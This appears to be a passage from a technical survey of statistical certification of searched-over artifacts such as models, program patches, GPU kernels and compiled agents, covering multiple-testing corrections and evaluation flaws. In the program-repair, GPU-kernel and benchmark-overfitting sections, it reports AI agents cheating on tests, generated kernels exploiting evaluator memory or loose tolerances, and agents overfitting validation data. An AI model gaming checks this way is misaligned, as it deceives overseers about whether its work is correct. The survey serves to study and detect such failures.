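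Picking the best-looking candidate and testing only that one on the same data is no safer than testing all 20. The candidate with the smallest p-value passes whenever any candidate passes, so the first two rates for 20 candidates are almost equal. An operator who used no statistical test and accepted any dataset whose measured averages met the limits accepted a bad one in every trial.

The figures for 100 candidates follow from the binomial formula. A candidate with a loss of 0.0205 passes a 5% test about 3.6% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 100 independent candidates passes is about 97%. With a fixed order or fresh data, a false certificate requires one particular candidate to pass, so the error rate is about 3.6%, however long the list is.

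The calculation assumes that the candidates' results are independent, and Zhang and colleagues built that assumption into the simulation. They note that the simulation does not model the similarity between related versions of a real model. If the 100 candidates always passed or failed together, even the uncorrected rule would err only about 3.6% of the time.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) compares similar rules on recorded hospital alarms. The system suppresses alarms it judges to be false, and the risk, meaning the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine, should be at most 5%. When the most permissive threshold with a measured risk within 5% was chosen, the risk on held-out data exceeded 5% in two thirds of runs. With an exact bound that ignored the number of thresholds tried, it exceeded 5% in 3 of the 14 runs that produced a policy. Learn then Test, which corrects for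 the number of thresholds, had no such failures.

These numbers are small, and a held-out sample only estimates the true risk. With a stronger model and more calibration data, all the methods stayed within the limit, so an uncorrected search does not always fail in practice.

### Corrections that go wrong

A correction protects the operator only if it counts every candidate. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) studies systems that recommend an action for a medical image, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. Harm means an inappropriate action for a severe case. In the paper's simulation, each of 100 candidates harms 1.1% of severe cases, which is above the 1% tolerance. Each candidate undergoes five tests because the method also makes separate claims about groups of patients. The 5% error budget is therefore split across 500 tests, leaving 0.01% for each.

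With this correction, between 0% and 0.25% of the simulated searches produced a false claim about overall harm. Li and Yu also simulated an operator who searches 2,500 candidates but keeps the level calculated for 100. The union bound on the risk is then 25% for the overall harm tests alone.

The actual risk depends on the number of cases. At a level of 0.01%, a candidate needs at least 917 severe cases without an error to pass. A candidate with a harm rate of 1.1% has a 0.004% chance of getting through 917 cases without one. If the results are independent, at least one of 100 such candidates passes in about 0.4% of searches, and at least one of 2,500 passes in about 9%. Leaving 2,400 candidates out of the count makes a false certificate about 24 times as likely. With fewer than 917 cases, no candidate can pass, so a simulated error rate of zero would be little evidence that the correction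 works.

A correction can also make a rule less safe if the rule tests the wrong hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues simulated an operator who releases an update unless a test detects significant harm on at least one requirement. The update violated one requirement by slightly more than the tolerance, and each requirement had 512 tests. With one requirement, the operator released the bad update in 92.7% of trials. With 32 requirements and a Bonferroni correction, the rate rose to 99.7%, because the correction made harm harder to detect. Under a rule that required evidence of acceptable performance on every requirement, the operator released it in only 2.6% of trials.

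### Searches that continue after a failure

Mahato and Dhungana also simulated a search that proposes one candidate per round and tests it on 250 fresh records. The tolerated violation rate was 10% for each of three requirements. Bad candidates had a violation rate of exactly 10% on one requirement and 2% on the others, while good candidates had 2% on all three. One version of the search tested every candidate at the 5% level. The other shrank the level each round, in proportion to 1/t² for round t.

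| Rounds | False certificate so far, 5% per round | False certificate so far, shrinking levels | Chance that a good candidate passes in this round, shrinking levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 3.0% | 91.4% |
| 25 | 54.9% | 3.1% | 81.3% |
| 50 | 79.8% | 3.2% | 65.1% |

The schedule gives about 61% of its budget to the first round, so most of its false certificates occur there. Later rounds get less, so by round 50 the search rejects about a third of good candidates, even though their violation rates are only a fifth of the tolerance. Using more than 250 records per round would reduce these rejections.

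Wu and colleagues tested their statistical Gödel machine on a program that calculates integrals. The program's only setting was the number of intervals into which it divides an integral, which could take seven values. They measured its quality as the share of 36 integrals that it calculated accurately enough. Each run had 40 rounds. In each round, the search proposed a new value and compared it with the current one on eight random integrals. The simplest acceptance rule adopted any value that did better in this screening. The other rules compared promising values with the current one on up to 1,024 further random draws.

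| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a 5% error budget for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Each rule had 2,000 runs, so a rule with no observed errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.2%. Certification with an error budget for the whole run used 8.9 times as many comparisons as screening, and nearly all of the extra comparisons came from testing on more data. Dividing the error budget across the run used only about 8% more comparisons than separate 5% tests, but it brought no measurable benefit here because the separate tests made no errors either.

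When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, screening alone made no false acceptances. All three rules that allowed changes had a 61.0% success rate, and certification with a whole-run budget used 3.2 times as many comparisons as screening. An operator with only seven settings and 36 integrals could have tested every combination, so this example mainly shows how the procedure behaves.

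The procedure was also run on a real image classifier. In each round, the search trained three versions of the current model and picked the one with the highest accuracy on development data. The first pick was 11.7 percentage points better than the current model on those data and 11.9 points better on 25,000 fresh draws from a held-out pool, so the procedure accepted it. The second pick was 0.43 points better on the development data but 0.02 points worse on the fresh draws, so the procedure rejected it. On another 12,804 images, the rejected version was 0.04 points better, so rejecting it gave up almost no accuracy. Two decisions are too few to estimate an error rate.

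### Good candidates that fail

In another simulation by Wu and colleagues, familywise control led to lower final quality and used more comparisons than a separate test for each change in all four settings. Some proposed changes were improvements, some had no effect and some were harmful. With a 5% test for each change, between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With familywise control, which set a 5% budget for the whole run, the rate was 0.15% to 0.20%.

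The loss was larger when the available improvements were smaller. When the largest available improvement was 0.25, the whole-run budget accepted 5.0 improvements per run instead of 5.4 and needed 20% more comparisons. When the largest was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 per run instead of 1.30, and the total improvement was about a quarter as large. These figures come from settings where earlier changes did not affect the chance of finding later ones.

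At least 98.7% of the reduction in familywise risk came from runs that had accepted changes with no effect but no harmful ones. Even with separate 5% tests, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. In the integration example, by contrast, every run with a false acceptance under screening had accepted a harmful change. Familywise risk counts both kinds of error equally, so a large reduction can bring either a large benefit or almost none.

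Wu and colleagues calculated that, with at most 512 observations, an improvement of 0.10 would pass 28.7% of the time at a fixed level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level the schedule gives to the tenth attempt. Their test was poorly suited to such a small improvement. The best possible test would pass it 73.3% of the time at the 5% level, but only about 15% of the time at the tenth attempt, so a better test would recover only some of the loss.

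Unnecessary corrections have a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues simulated one good update that had to meet several requirements, with 512 tests for each. By the intersection–union argument, a single release decision does not require dividing the error budget among the requirements. With eight requirements, the update was released in 69.4% of trials using the full error budget for each requirement and 15.7% using a divided budget. With 32 requirements, the rates were 23.9% and zero. Increasing the number of tests to 2,048 raised both rates to almost 100%.

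Searching on one dataset and certifying on another also loses some of the possible improvement. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues searched 441 mixtures of an old and a new model, picked one and tested it on fresh data. None of the 4,000 trials at each sample size released a harmful mixture. With 128 examples per requirement in each dataset, the released models achieved on average 15% of the largest gain that the requirements allowed. The share rose to 55% with 512 examples and 72% with 2,048.

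In the experiment on handwritten digits, every update failed certification. An update was allowed to lose up to three points of accuracy on each digit, but the margin of error was about 41 points. Reducing that margin to three points would take about 6,658 examples per digit instead of 36. In one version of the experiment, four of the five rejected updates were more accurate overall on held-out images than the current model.

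### Better procedures and shorter lists

A better correction can keep some good candidates from being rejected. In *StepCOPS*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) compared Holm with Bonferroni on 24 language model configurations, which combined six models, two system prompts and two sampling settings. For each configuration, they wanted to certify a score that at least 90% of its answers would reach. They used one set of prompts to propose these scores and 2,500 fresh prompts to test them. Other language models scored the answers, so the certificates don't establish how people would judge the answers.

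In the worked example, Holm certifies a tenth configuration that Bonferroni misses. After nine passes, Holm compares the next p-value with 0.05/15, or 0.0033, while Bonferroni still uses 0.05/24, or 0.0021, so the tenth p-value must lie between the two. This configuration had the highest certified minimum score, so certifying it changed which configuration the operator would choose.

Over 500 trials, Holm certified an average of 10.8 configurations and Bonferroni 7.4. Holm failed to find a configuration with an acceptable minimum score in 2.4% of trials, compared with 5.6% for Bonferroni. The certified minimum of the chosen configuration was 1.5 points higher with Holm on a 100-point scale. Holm can do better here because the tests tolerate some low scores, which gives the configurations different p-values.

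More elaborate corrections seem to help less when there is plenty of data. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) compares a Bonferroni method with an exact correction for ranking six simulated models. The exact method found about 7% more of the true differences after 500 test items, but at most 3% more after 4,000. A sharper correction reduces the number of items needed by a roughly fixed amount, which matters less as the test grows.

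An operator can also shorten the list before certification, but this may remove the best candidate. Li and Yu started with 2,394 policies for recommending actions from chest X-rays and used separate data to choose shortlists of different lengths. They then tested the shortlisted policies on 366 severe cases, with a tolerance of 1%.

| Policies on the shortlist | Harmful actions by the chosen policy | Upper bound on its harm rate | Severe cases needed with no errors |
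|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 366 | 3.1% | 459 |
| 50 | 4 of 366 | 4.5% | 848 |
| 250 | 2 of 366 | 4.0% | 1,008 |
| 2,394 | 2 of 366 | 4.7% | 1,233 |

The longer lists contained a policy with half as many harmful actions as the policy on the shortlist of one. Its harm rate on separate test data was also lower, at 0.50% instead of 0.68%. However, after the correction for 250 policies, it had a weaker bound than the worse policy had on the shortlist of one. No shortlist could produce a certificate, because even a perfect record on 366 cases would not have been enough.

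### When the question is about the generator

Mahato and Dhungana also compared ways to certify a program that generates datasets. In their main simulation, 95% of its datasets were good, and the goal was to show that more than 80% were. The operator tested 1,000 datasets on the same 1,000 records. Certifying datasets individually with Holm and counting the successes reached the goal in 5.6% of trials. The direct method counts good scores and subtracts an allowance for bad datasets that score well by luck. It reached the goal in 64.2% of trials.

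The ranking depends on the noise in the scores. In a second simulation with less noise, the direct method was worse than individual certification in 36 of 45 settings and better in none. The allowance is necessary. When exactly 80% of the datasets were good and the operator left out the allowance, 8.05% of trials produced a false certificate, above the 5% target. With the allowance, no trials did, but the bound was then too weak to ever certify a generator in that setting.

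### How bad and how similar the candidates are

How much a correction helps depends strongly on assumptions the researcher chooses. Mahato and Dhungana simulated 1,000 datasets, about 200 of them bad, with a tolerance of 10% and 500 test records. They varied only the rate at which the bad datasets violated the requirement they failed. The table shows the chance of at least one false certificate.

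| Violation rate of bad datasets | Separate tests at 2.5% | Holm |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 97.7% | 1.3% |
| 10.2% | 93.3% | 0.8% |
| 12.0% | 6.0% | 0.01% |

In simulations, an uncorrected search therefore almost always fails when the candidates are at the limit, but rarely fails when they are slightly worse. Most simulations here use candidates at or just beyond the limit, which is appropriate for checking a guarantee but exaggerates the danger of a search whose bad candidates are much worse.

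The results also depend on the type of test. In three further simulations by Mahato and Dhungana with continuous losses, separate tests never issued a false certificate, probably because the general bound for such losses is more cautious than an exact test for pass-or-fail results. That caution can also leave good datasets uncertified. When a small group of records caused most of the losses, the method certified none of the good datasets with 1,000 records.

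Good artifacts can pass more often when their results on different requirements are correlated. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 32 requirements, a good update passed 23.9% of the time when the results were independent, and 95.7% of the time when they all depended on the same random test conditions. The rate of harmful releases was just under 3% in both cases, within the proven 5% limit.

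Dependence between test inputs, however, can break the guarantee. Shihab and colleagues tested this on recordings of simulated control tasks, where all the certified bounds should have been correct at least 95% of the time. With independent recordings, they were all correct 95.7% of the time. When the test data consisted of consecutive pieces of the same recordings, the rate fell to 91.8%, and to 83.9% with stronger dependence.

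Simulations can check whether a procedure's statistical guarantee holds under known conditions, but they cannot show how often a particular compiler produces bad programs or how much those programs' failures overlap. Measuring these requires running real candidates on many more inputs than the search used.

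## What real searches over programs have found

A program can pass all its tests and still fail in use for three reasons. First, the tests may be a fair sample that happens to miss the inputs on which the program fails. Choosing among many candidates makes such lucky passes more likely. Second, the tests may be unrepresentative, so that inputs rare in testing are common in use. Third, the checker may be flawed and accept wrong outputs. A search can find such a flaw by accident, because it keeps whatever the checker accepts.

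The formulas for familywise risk deal only with lucky passes. Further tests can show which cause is at work:

| New test | Lucky pass | Unrepresentative tests | Flawed checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs from the same source, same checker | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inputs from actual use, same checker | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Original inputs, better checker | Passes | Passes | Fails |

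The table assumes that the failures have a single cause and that the new samples are large enough to expose them. Few studies make all these comparisons, so the cause often remains uncertain.

### A rule missing from the sample

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, made the comparison with fresh inputs for 1,034 generated programs called "code world models", which are simulators that a language model writes and a planner uses to choose actions. One simulates a cart on a track with a wall. In the main experiments, the written description left out the wall, so the language model could learn about it only from examples. Each program had to reproduce 40 recorded runs of random driving almost exactly, and the language model could revise it after a failure.

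Of the 1,034 programs, 650 reproduced their own sample perfectly. When Aguilar Martín tested these on an independent sample of the same size, 40 failed, and 39 of them failed only where a rare rule applied, such as the one for the wall.

These were lucky passes, but in the cart example the luck did not depend on a large search. With the wall in its usual position, a random run hits it 1.14% of the time, so 40 runs all miss it with probability 0.9886^40, or 63%. In the experiment, 20 of 40 samples contained no collision. A program without a wall would have passed just as often if someone had chosen it before drawing the sample. Rejecting that program with 95% confidence takes 262 runs.

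An independent sample of 40 runs can miss the wall just as easily. Of 60 programs that left out a rule because it never appeared in their own sample, 25 also passed the independent sample. Three other programs passed with an invented rule, which Aguilar Martín found only by checking them on a dense grid of inputs. So at least 28 of the 613 programs that passed the independent sample were wrong on some inputs.

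The random runs also did not represent how the planner used the simulator. The track had a large reward behind the wall, so a planner whose simulator omitted the wall drove towards the reward and got stuck in every episode. Its average return was about as low as that of random actions. A certificate with a 2% tolerance on random runs could therefore be correct even if the simulator fails every time the planner relies on it.

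### Program repair

Automatic program repair starts with a program that fails some of its tests, tries many edits and accepts a patch that makes all the tests pass. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches that three early systems had reported. Most of the patches did not produce the right outputs even on the tests used to accept them. The systems had accepted them because the evaluation scripts were flawed, and some scripts checked only that the program exited without an error. The overwhelming majority of the patches were wrong, and most of them amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues also built a system that could only delete functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as the earlier systems.

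Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, repaired students' programs with one test suite and judged the results with a second, independent suite. The patches were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, repair was as likely to make passing tests fail as to make failing tests pass. Patches were better when the suite used for repair covered more of the program. Neither suite was a random sample of real inputs, so we cannot tell from these results whether lucky passes or unrepresentative tests were responsible.

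Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, counted the patches that two later systems could produce. Typically, a bug had at most one correct patch, and wrong patches that passed every test were orders of magnitude more common. If one correct patch and 100 wrong ones pass, a random choice among them is right about 1% of the time. Searching more kinds of edits could reduce the number of bugs a system fixed correctly, partly because more wrong patches passed. Long and Rinard concluded that a repair system needs information beyond the test suite.

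Language models have such information because they have learned what ordinary code looks like. In Aguilar Martín's experiments with simple stops, such as the cart's wall, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the sample contained at least one collision. One of the failed repairs stopped the cart only at low speed and within 0.15 units of the wall. It fitted the collisions in the sample but not others, and the acceptance test rejected it. When the rule applied inside a two-dimensional region, such as a circle, the language models recovered it in none of 156 attempts, even though they could write it correctly from a description.

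Agents that repair or write code can also cheat. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and Lynch (2025) looked for cheating with held-out tests, a language-model judge and a detector for edits to the test files. They observed explicit cheating by two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, but the held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Fresh tests are a good way to catch programs that passed by luck, but an operator who suspects cheating should also inspect the code.

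### Choosing among generated programs

The simplest way to select generated code is "best-of-N", which generates several programs and returns the first that passes the visible tests. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (İşcan, 2026) compared it with 26 more elaborate methods for choosing, checking or repairing programs, with the same amount of generation for each. The programs came from very small language models, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. None of the 26 increased the number of programs that passed hidden tests.

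A better selection method can help only if the pool contains both a correct program and a wrong one that would otherwise be chosen. Such pools were rare. On 16 of 30 hard tasks, the weak model produced no correct program in 16 attempts. With a more capable model, almost all the programs that passed the visible tests were correct, so there were few wrong ones to avoid.

Some programs passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. On the two public benchmarks in the study, the hidden suite extends the visible one with tests designed to expose mistakes. These results therefore can't show whether a wrong program passed the visible tests by luck or because those tests were unrepresentative.

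İşcan found that the evaluation procedure rejected some correct programs. For example, a program could fail because it named its function "Add" when the test called "add". Fixing the names and extracting the code more carefully raised the number of tasks one small model solved from 29 to 41 on the first benchmark and from 128 to 161 on the second.

İşcan also calculated how many tasks it takes to show that a new selection method does no harm, meaning that it does not replace correct programs with wrong ones. Under the formula for one fixed artifact, 45 tasks without harm show with 90% confidence that the method does harm on at most 5% of tasks. An operator who picked one of the 26 methods after seeing the results would need 109 such tasks. In İşcan's own results, a method that stops generating early appeared to save about 19% of the samples without harm, but İşcan notes that the bound on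 its harm does not correct for choosing the stopping threshold.

A selection method can make fewer errors if it is allowed to return no program. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, generated 100 programs per task, ran them on the same inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. Their method returns a program from the largest group if that group is large enough, and otherwise returns nothing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs among those returned fell from about 65% to 2%. With a stricter threshold it fell to zero, but the method returned programs for only 15.6% of the problems.

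The remaining errors came from misreading the task. Programs with random slips tend to produce different wrong outputs, so they rarely form a large group, but many programs can share one misunderstanding. The overlapping failures that Ron and colleagues found in the missile-interceptor programs would cause the same problem for this method.

### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out an operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. *KernelBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can write kernels that run faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It checks correctness by comparing each new kernel's outputs with the standard version's on five random inputs.

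Even with a perfect checker, five clean test results support only a 45% upper bound on the violation rate of one fixed kernel, at 95% confidence. For a kernel chosen from 120 candidates, the bound rises to 79%. Searches of this size are realistic. The company Sakana AI published an archive of about 30,000 kernels, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). That is roughly 120 kernels for each of the benchmark's 250 tasks.

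The best-documented failures, however, come from flaws in the checker. Sakana's archive came from the AI CUDA Engineer, which the company announced in February 2025 with claims of 10- to 100-fold speedups. Outside analysts could not confirm those claims. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes avoided the correctness check.

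Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a kernel that does no work but passes because of how the evaluator reuses memory. This kind of cheating was possible because the original benchmark ran the standard version first. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a generated program could then retrieve the standard version's results and return them as its own. A search for speed favours such programs because copying an answer is usually faster than computing it.

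A loose tolerance for rounding errors can have a similar effect. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes the check on 4 of 60 problems. In one of these, the kernel must turn each row of 393,216 numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1. A typical fraction is about 2.5 millionths, so zeros pass because the check allows errors of up to 0.01.

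Two wrong kernels passed the check on this problem. One worked on blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row summed to 384. Agarwal and colleagues thought it was their best result for two days. The other filled in only 0.3% of its output and appeared to be 283 times faster than the standard version, a speedup that is physically impossible for this operation. Nobody had trained or instructed the language model to exploit the check. Testing either kernel on 299 random inputs instead of five would not have helped, because the checker would have accepted the wrong outputs every time.

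Random inputs can also fail to expose errors. *Establishing Best Practices* found tasks whose output barely depends on the input. In one, the function subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero, so any input below 2 gives zero. The benchmark also did not vary the size of the inputs or their layout in memory. After writing further tests for suspected flaws, the auditors concluded that the benchmark overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%. This figure combines several kinds of flaw, and tests aimed at particular weaknesses cannot show how often a kernel would fail in use.

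In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted bugs in nine kernels, and a check that used a fixed input size accepted all nine. A stricter check with varied sizes and tighter tolerances rejected all nine and accepted 15 correct kernels. One bug affected only inputs that did not fill a complete block of memory. It caused no failures in 10 tests at regular sizes, but 6 failures in 10 tests at sizes chosen near block boundaries. More tests at regular sizes would not have found it. Because Sarkar planted the bugs, the experiment does not show how common such bugs are in generated code.

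Researchers have since proposed several stricter evaluations. Agarwal and colleagues measure errors relative to the size of the correct output, check how much of the output the kernel has written, and test known properties such as rows summing to 1. Each check alone catches both of their false passes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) introduces a new test system after finding wrong kernels with apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times. The KernelBench team has also revised its tasks and tests.

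*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* adds a review for cheating. For each of 59 problems, the reviewers took the fastest kernel in Sakana's archive that had passed the correctness test. If they judged that it cheated, they moved on to the next fastest. This search stops at the first kernel that passes review, so each cheating kernel reviewed is another chance to accept one by mistake. If the review missed 5% of cheating kernels, its mistakes were independent, and the 20 fastest kernels all cheated, it would accept one of them 64% of the time.

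### A compiled program that received new kinds of input

The compiler AUTO replaces steps of an AI agent with small programs. A guard compares each new input with the recorded ones and sends unfamiliar inputs back to an AI model. To change the inputs after testing, Jaber and Jaber ran AUTO on a stream of 300 support tickets and introduced new kinds of ticket at three points.

With a loose guard, the compiled program answered 272 tickets and got 133 wrong (48.9%), according to the researchers' labels. In 32 of these, it classified a security problem as a software bug. With a stricter guard, it answered 194 tickets and got 55 wrong (28.4%). The main cause was unrepresentative tests, since the earlier recordings did not contain the new kinds of ticket. No number of extra tests on the old kinds would have exposed the problem. A guard that compares wording can also miss new kinds of ticket, because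 a fraud report may look much like an ordinary billing question.

The exact share due to the change in inputs is unclear. The stream used six labels, but the agent AUTO was copying had only three. In a third run, where unfamiliar tickets went back to this agent, 53.8% of the compiled answers disagreed with the researchers' labels. On previously recorded inputs, 96.9% of the compiled answers matched the agent's. The compiler was therefore copying an agent that could not do the full task, so matching that agent's answers is a flawed check of whether the labels are right. The 300 tickets also contained only 56 distinct texts, so one mistake could count several times.

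### Superoptimisers and proofs of equivalence

All these searches use tests to decide which programs to accept. A proof that covers every input rules out lucky passes. The difference is easiest to see in superoptimisers, which search for the fastest or shortest code that does the same thing as an existing program.

Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, tried sequences of machine instructions in order of length. Running each sequence on a few test inputs quickly eliminated almost all the wrong ones, and a person could then check the few that remained. Tests alone are risky because the new code has to match the old on every input. If a routine for absolute values is wrong only for the most negative 32-bit integer, a billion random tests would miss the error 79% of the time.

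STOKE (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, *Stochastic Superoptimization*, 2013) makes random changes to a program and scores the results for speed and for correctness on test inputs. When a candidate passes all the tests, an automated theorem prover tries to show that it is equivalent to the original. If the prover finds an input on which the two differ, STOKE adds that input to the tests.

A proof of equivalence remains valid however many candidates the search has tried, because a sound prover never accepts a false claim. Each bad candidate has zero probability of passing, so the union bound is zero for any number of candidates K. The search can also use the prover's counterexamples freely, because the proof covers every input rather than a sample. Aguilar Martín draws the same contrast between a complete verifier, which finds a counterexample if one exists, and a sampling test, which can miss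 it.

The proof still rests on several assumptions. The original program must be correct, because an equivalent program has the same bugs. The prover's model of the processor must match the real one, and the proof must cover everything that matters to the surrounding code, such as changes to memory. The prover must also be free of bugs, and a longer search would have more chances to find a program that a buggy prover wrongly accepts. Running the finished program on random inputs takes little effort and can catch some of these errors, because it uses the real processor instead of the prover's model.

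Proofs are also limited in scope. The 2013 version of STOKE handled only code without loops. When a prover cannot determine whether two programs are equivalent, a search that requires proof has to reject the candidate, even if it is correct.

### Repeated probes of a compiled neural network

Equivalence is harder to establish for compilers that speed up neural networks. These compilers often reorder calculations, which changes how numbers are rounded and occasionally changes the network's prediction. Researchers have verified individual transformations, but *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses random tests to check the complete compiled network. Its verifier takes an input, such as an image, and draws random variations of it within a given distance. It accepts the compiled network if the original and compiled versions almost always make the same prediction, rejects it if they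 disagree too often, and otherwise returns no verdict.

In one experiment that allowed disagreement on at most 0.1% of variations, the verifier accepted 817 of 840 combinations of input and compiler. Each check had a 1% error level, so the guarantee allows an average of up to 8.4 false acceptances across the 840 checks. Li and colleagues note that a joint claim about many inputs would require dividing the error budget further.

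Li and colleagues also searched for the largest distance at which at most 1% of variations change the compiled network's prediction. The search starts at zero, then tries 0.1 and doubles the distance until the verifier no longer accepts. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest accepted distance and the smallest one that failed. Each probe has 99% confidence, but they state that the searches have "no search-wide" guarantee at that level. With at most 22 to 32 probes, the union bound guarantees only 68% to 78% confidence for the whole search.

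Accounting for the order of the probes gives a somewhat better bound. The doubling phase stops at the first distance that fails, so it is a fixed-sequence test and uses the 1% error level only once. The midpoint tests continue after a failure, so each needs its own 1%. They make up slightly less than half of the probes, so the confidence for the whole search is about 84% to 89%.

The actual error rate may be much lower. In 7,000 simulated checks with known violation rates above the limit, the verifier made no false acceptances. Li and colleagues also found that dividing the error budget among the probes restored 99% confidence for the whole search. This required about 1.5 times as many samples and changed the resulting distances by less than 1%.

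## Why reused machine-learning test sets have misled less than the bounds allow

Machine-learning researchers often tune their models on a public test set and then report scores on the same set. When researchers collected new test data, the models that had led on the old data mostly still led, even though with thousands of models competing, we would expect luck to explain much of the best scores.

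### Two studies from 2019

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after almost ten years of heavy use. They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and repeated the labelling process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

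The models' ranking barely changed. The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. They also built two other versions of the new ImageNet set from images that human annotators had selected more consistently, and average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three versions. Their design cannot rule out that reuse had inflated every model's old score by the same amount.

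Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. In the largest competitions scored by accuracy, one of which had 35,247 submissions, the two scores differed by about one point at most, even among the top 10% of submissions. Many of these small gaps were larger than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred. The competitions with large gaps mostly had tiny test sets, such as 90 public examples, or a split that was not random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

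Individual contestants could still be misled by their public scores. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team finished first on the public data but eighth on the private data.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2019 studies cover older models and searches run largely by people. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of reuse directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each search, they tried 30 random configurations and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a task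 of recognising paraphrases. The top-ranked type of model stayed the same on all five tasks. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 searches, both methods picked the same configuration, so choosing on the test set did not raise the reported accuracy.

This is a mild test because random search does not learn from earlier results. A small average can also hide occasional large failures. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed data from seven earlier collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs with almost no improvement to lose. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the search never abandoned a better configuration for one that only looked better. In about 10%, it ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

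Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had automated research agents built on the language model Claude develop models for eight tasks. The agents overfitted little under a neutral prompt. When the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score whatever it took, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

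In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent overfitted without any such encouragement. It searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The feedback came from just six models, so the agent could fit them almost perfectly. Over 34 candidate methods, the prediction error on those six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

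### Selection and leakage on language-model leaderboards

Testing many versions of a language model and publishing only the best score is a form of selection. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants can require the same winning margin as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

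They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was not statistically significant, even without correcting for selection. A leaderboard can therefore get the broad order right even when neighbouring ranks give little evidence of which model is better. Selection can also affect practical decisions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that reporting the winner's score from a search over prompts can change the conclusion about whether tuning beats the default prompt.

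Leakage means that test questions were in a model's training data. It can inflate the score of even a single, unselected model, much as a lookup table passes the tests it has stored, so correcting for the number of candidates does not help. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have not been further trained for particular uses, reproduce complete test questions and answers from 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking.

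Training on test questions can inflate scores much more than ordinary tuning does. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on the questions from six benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher on them than one trained on a similar amount of clean data. Low inflation from selection therefore doesn't show that a public benchmark is still sound.

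### Why selection did so little damage

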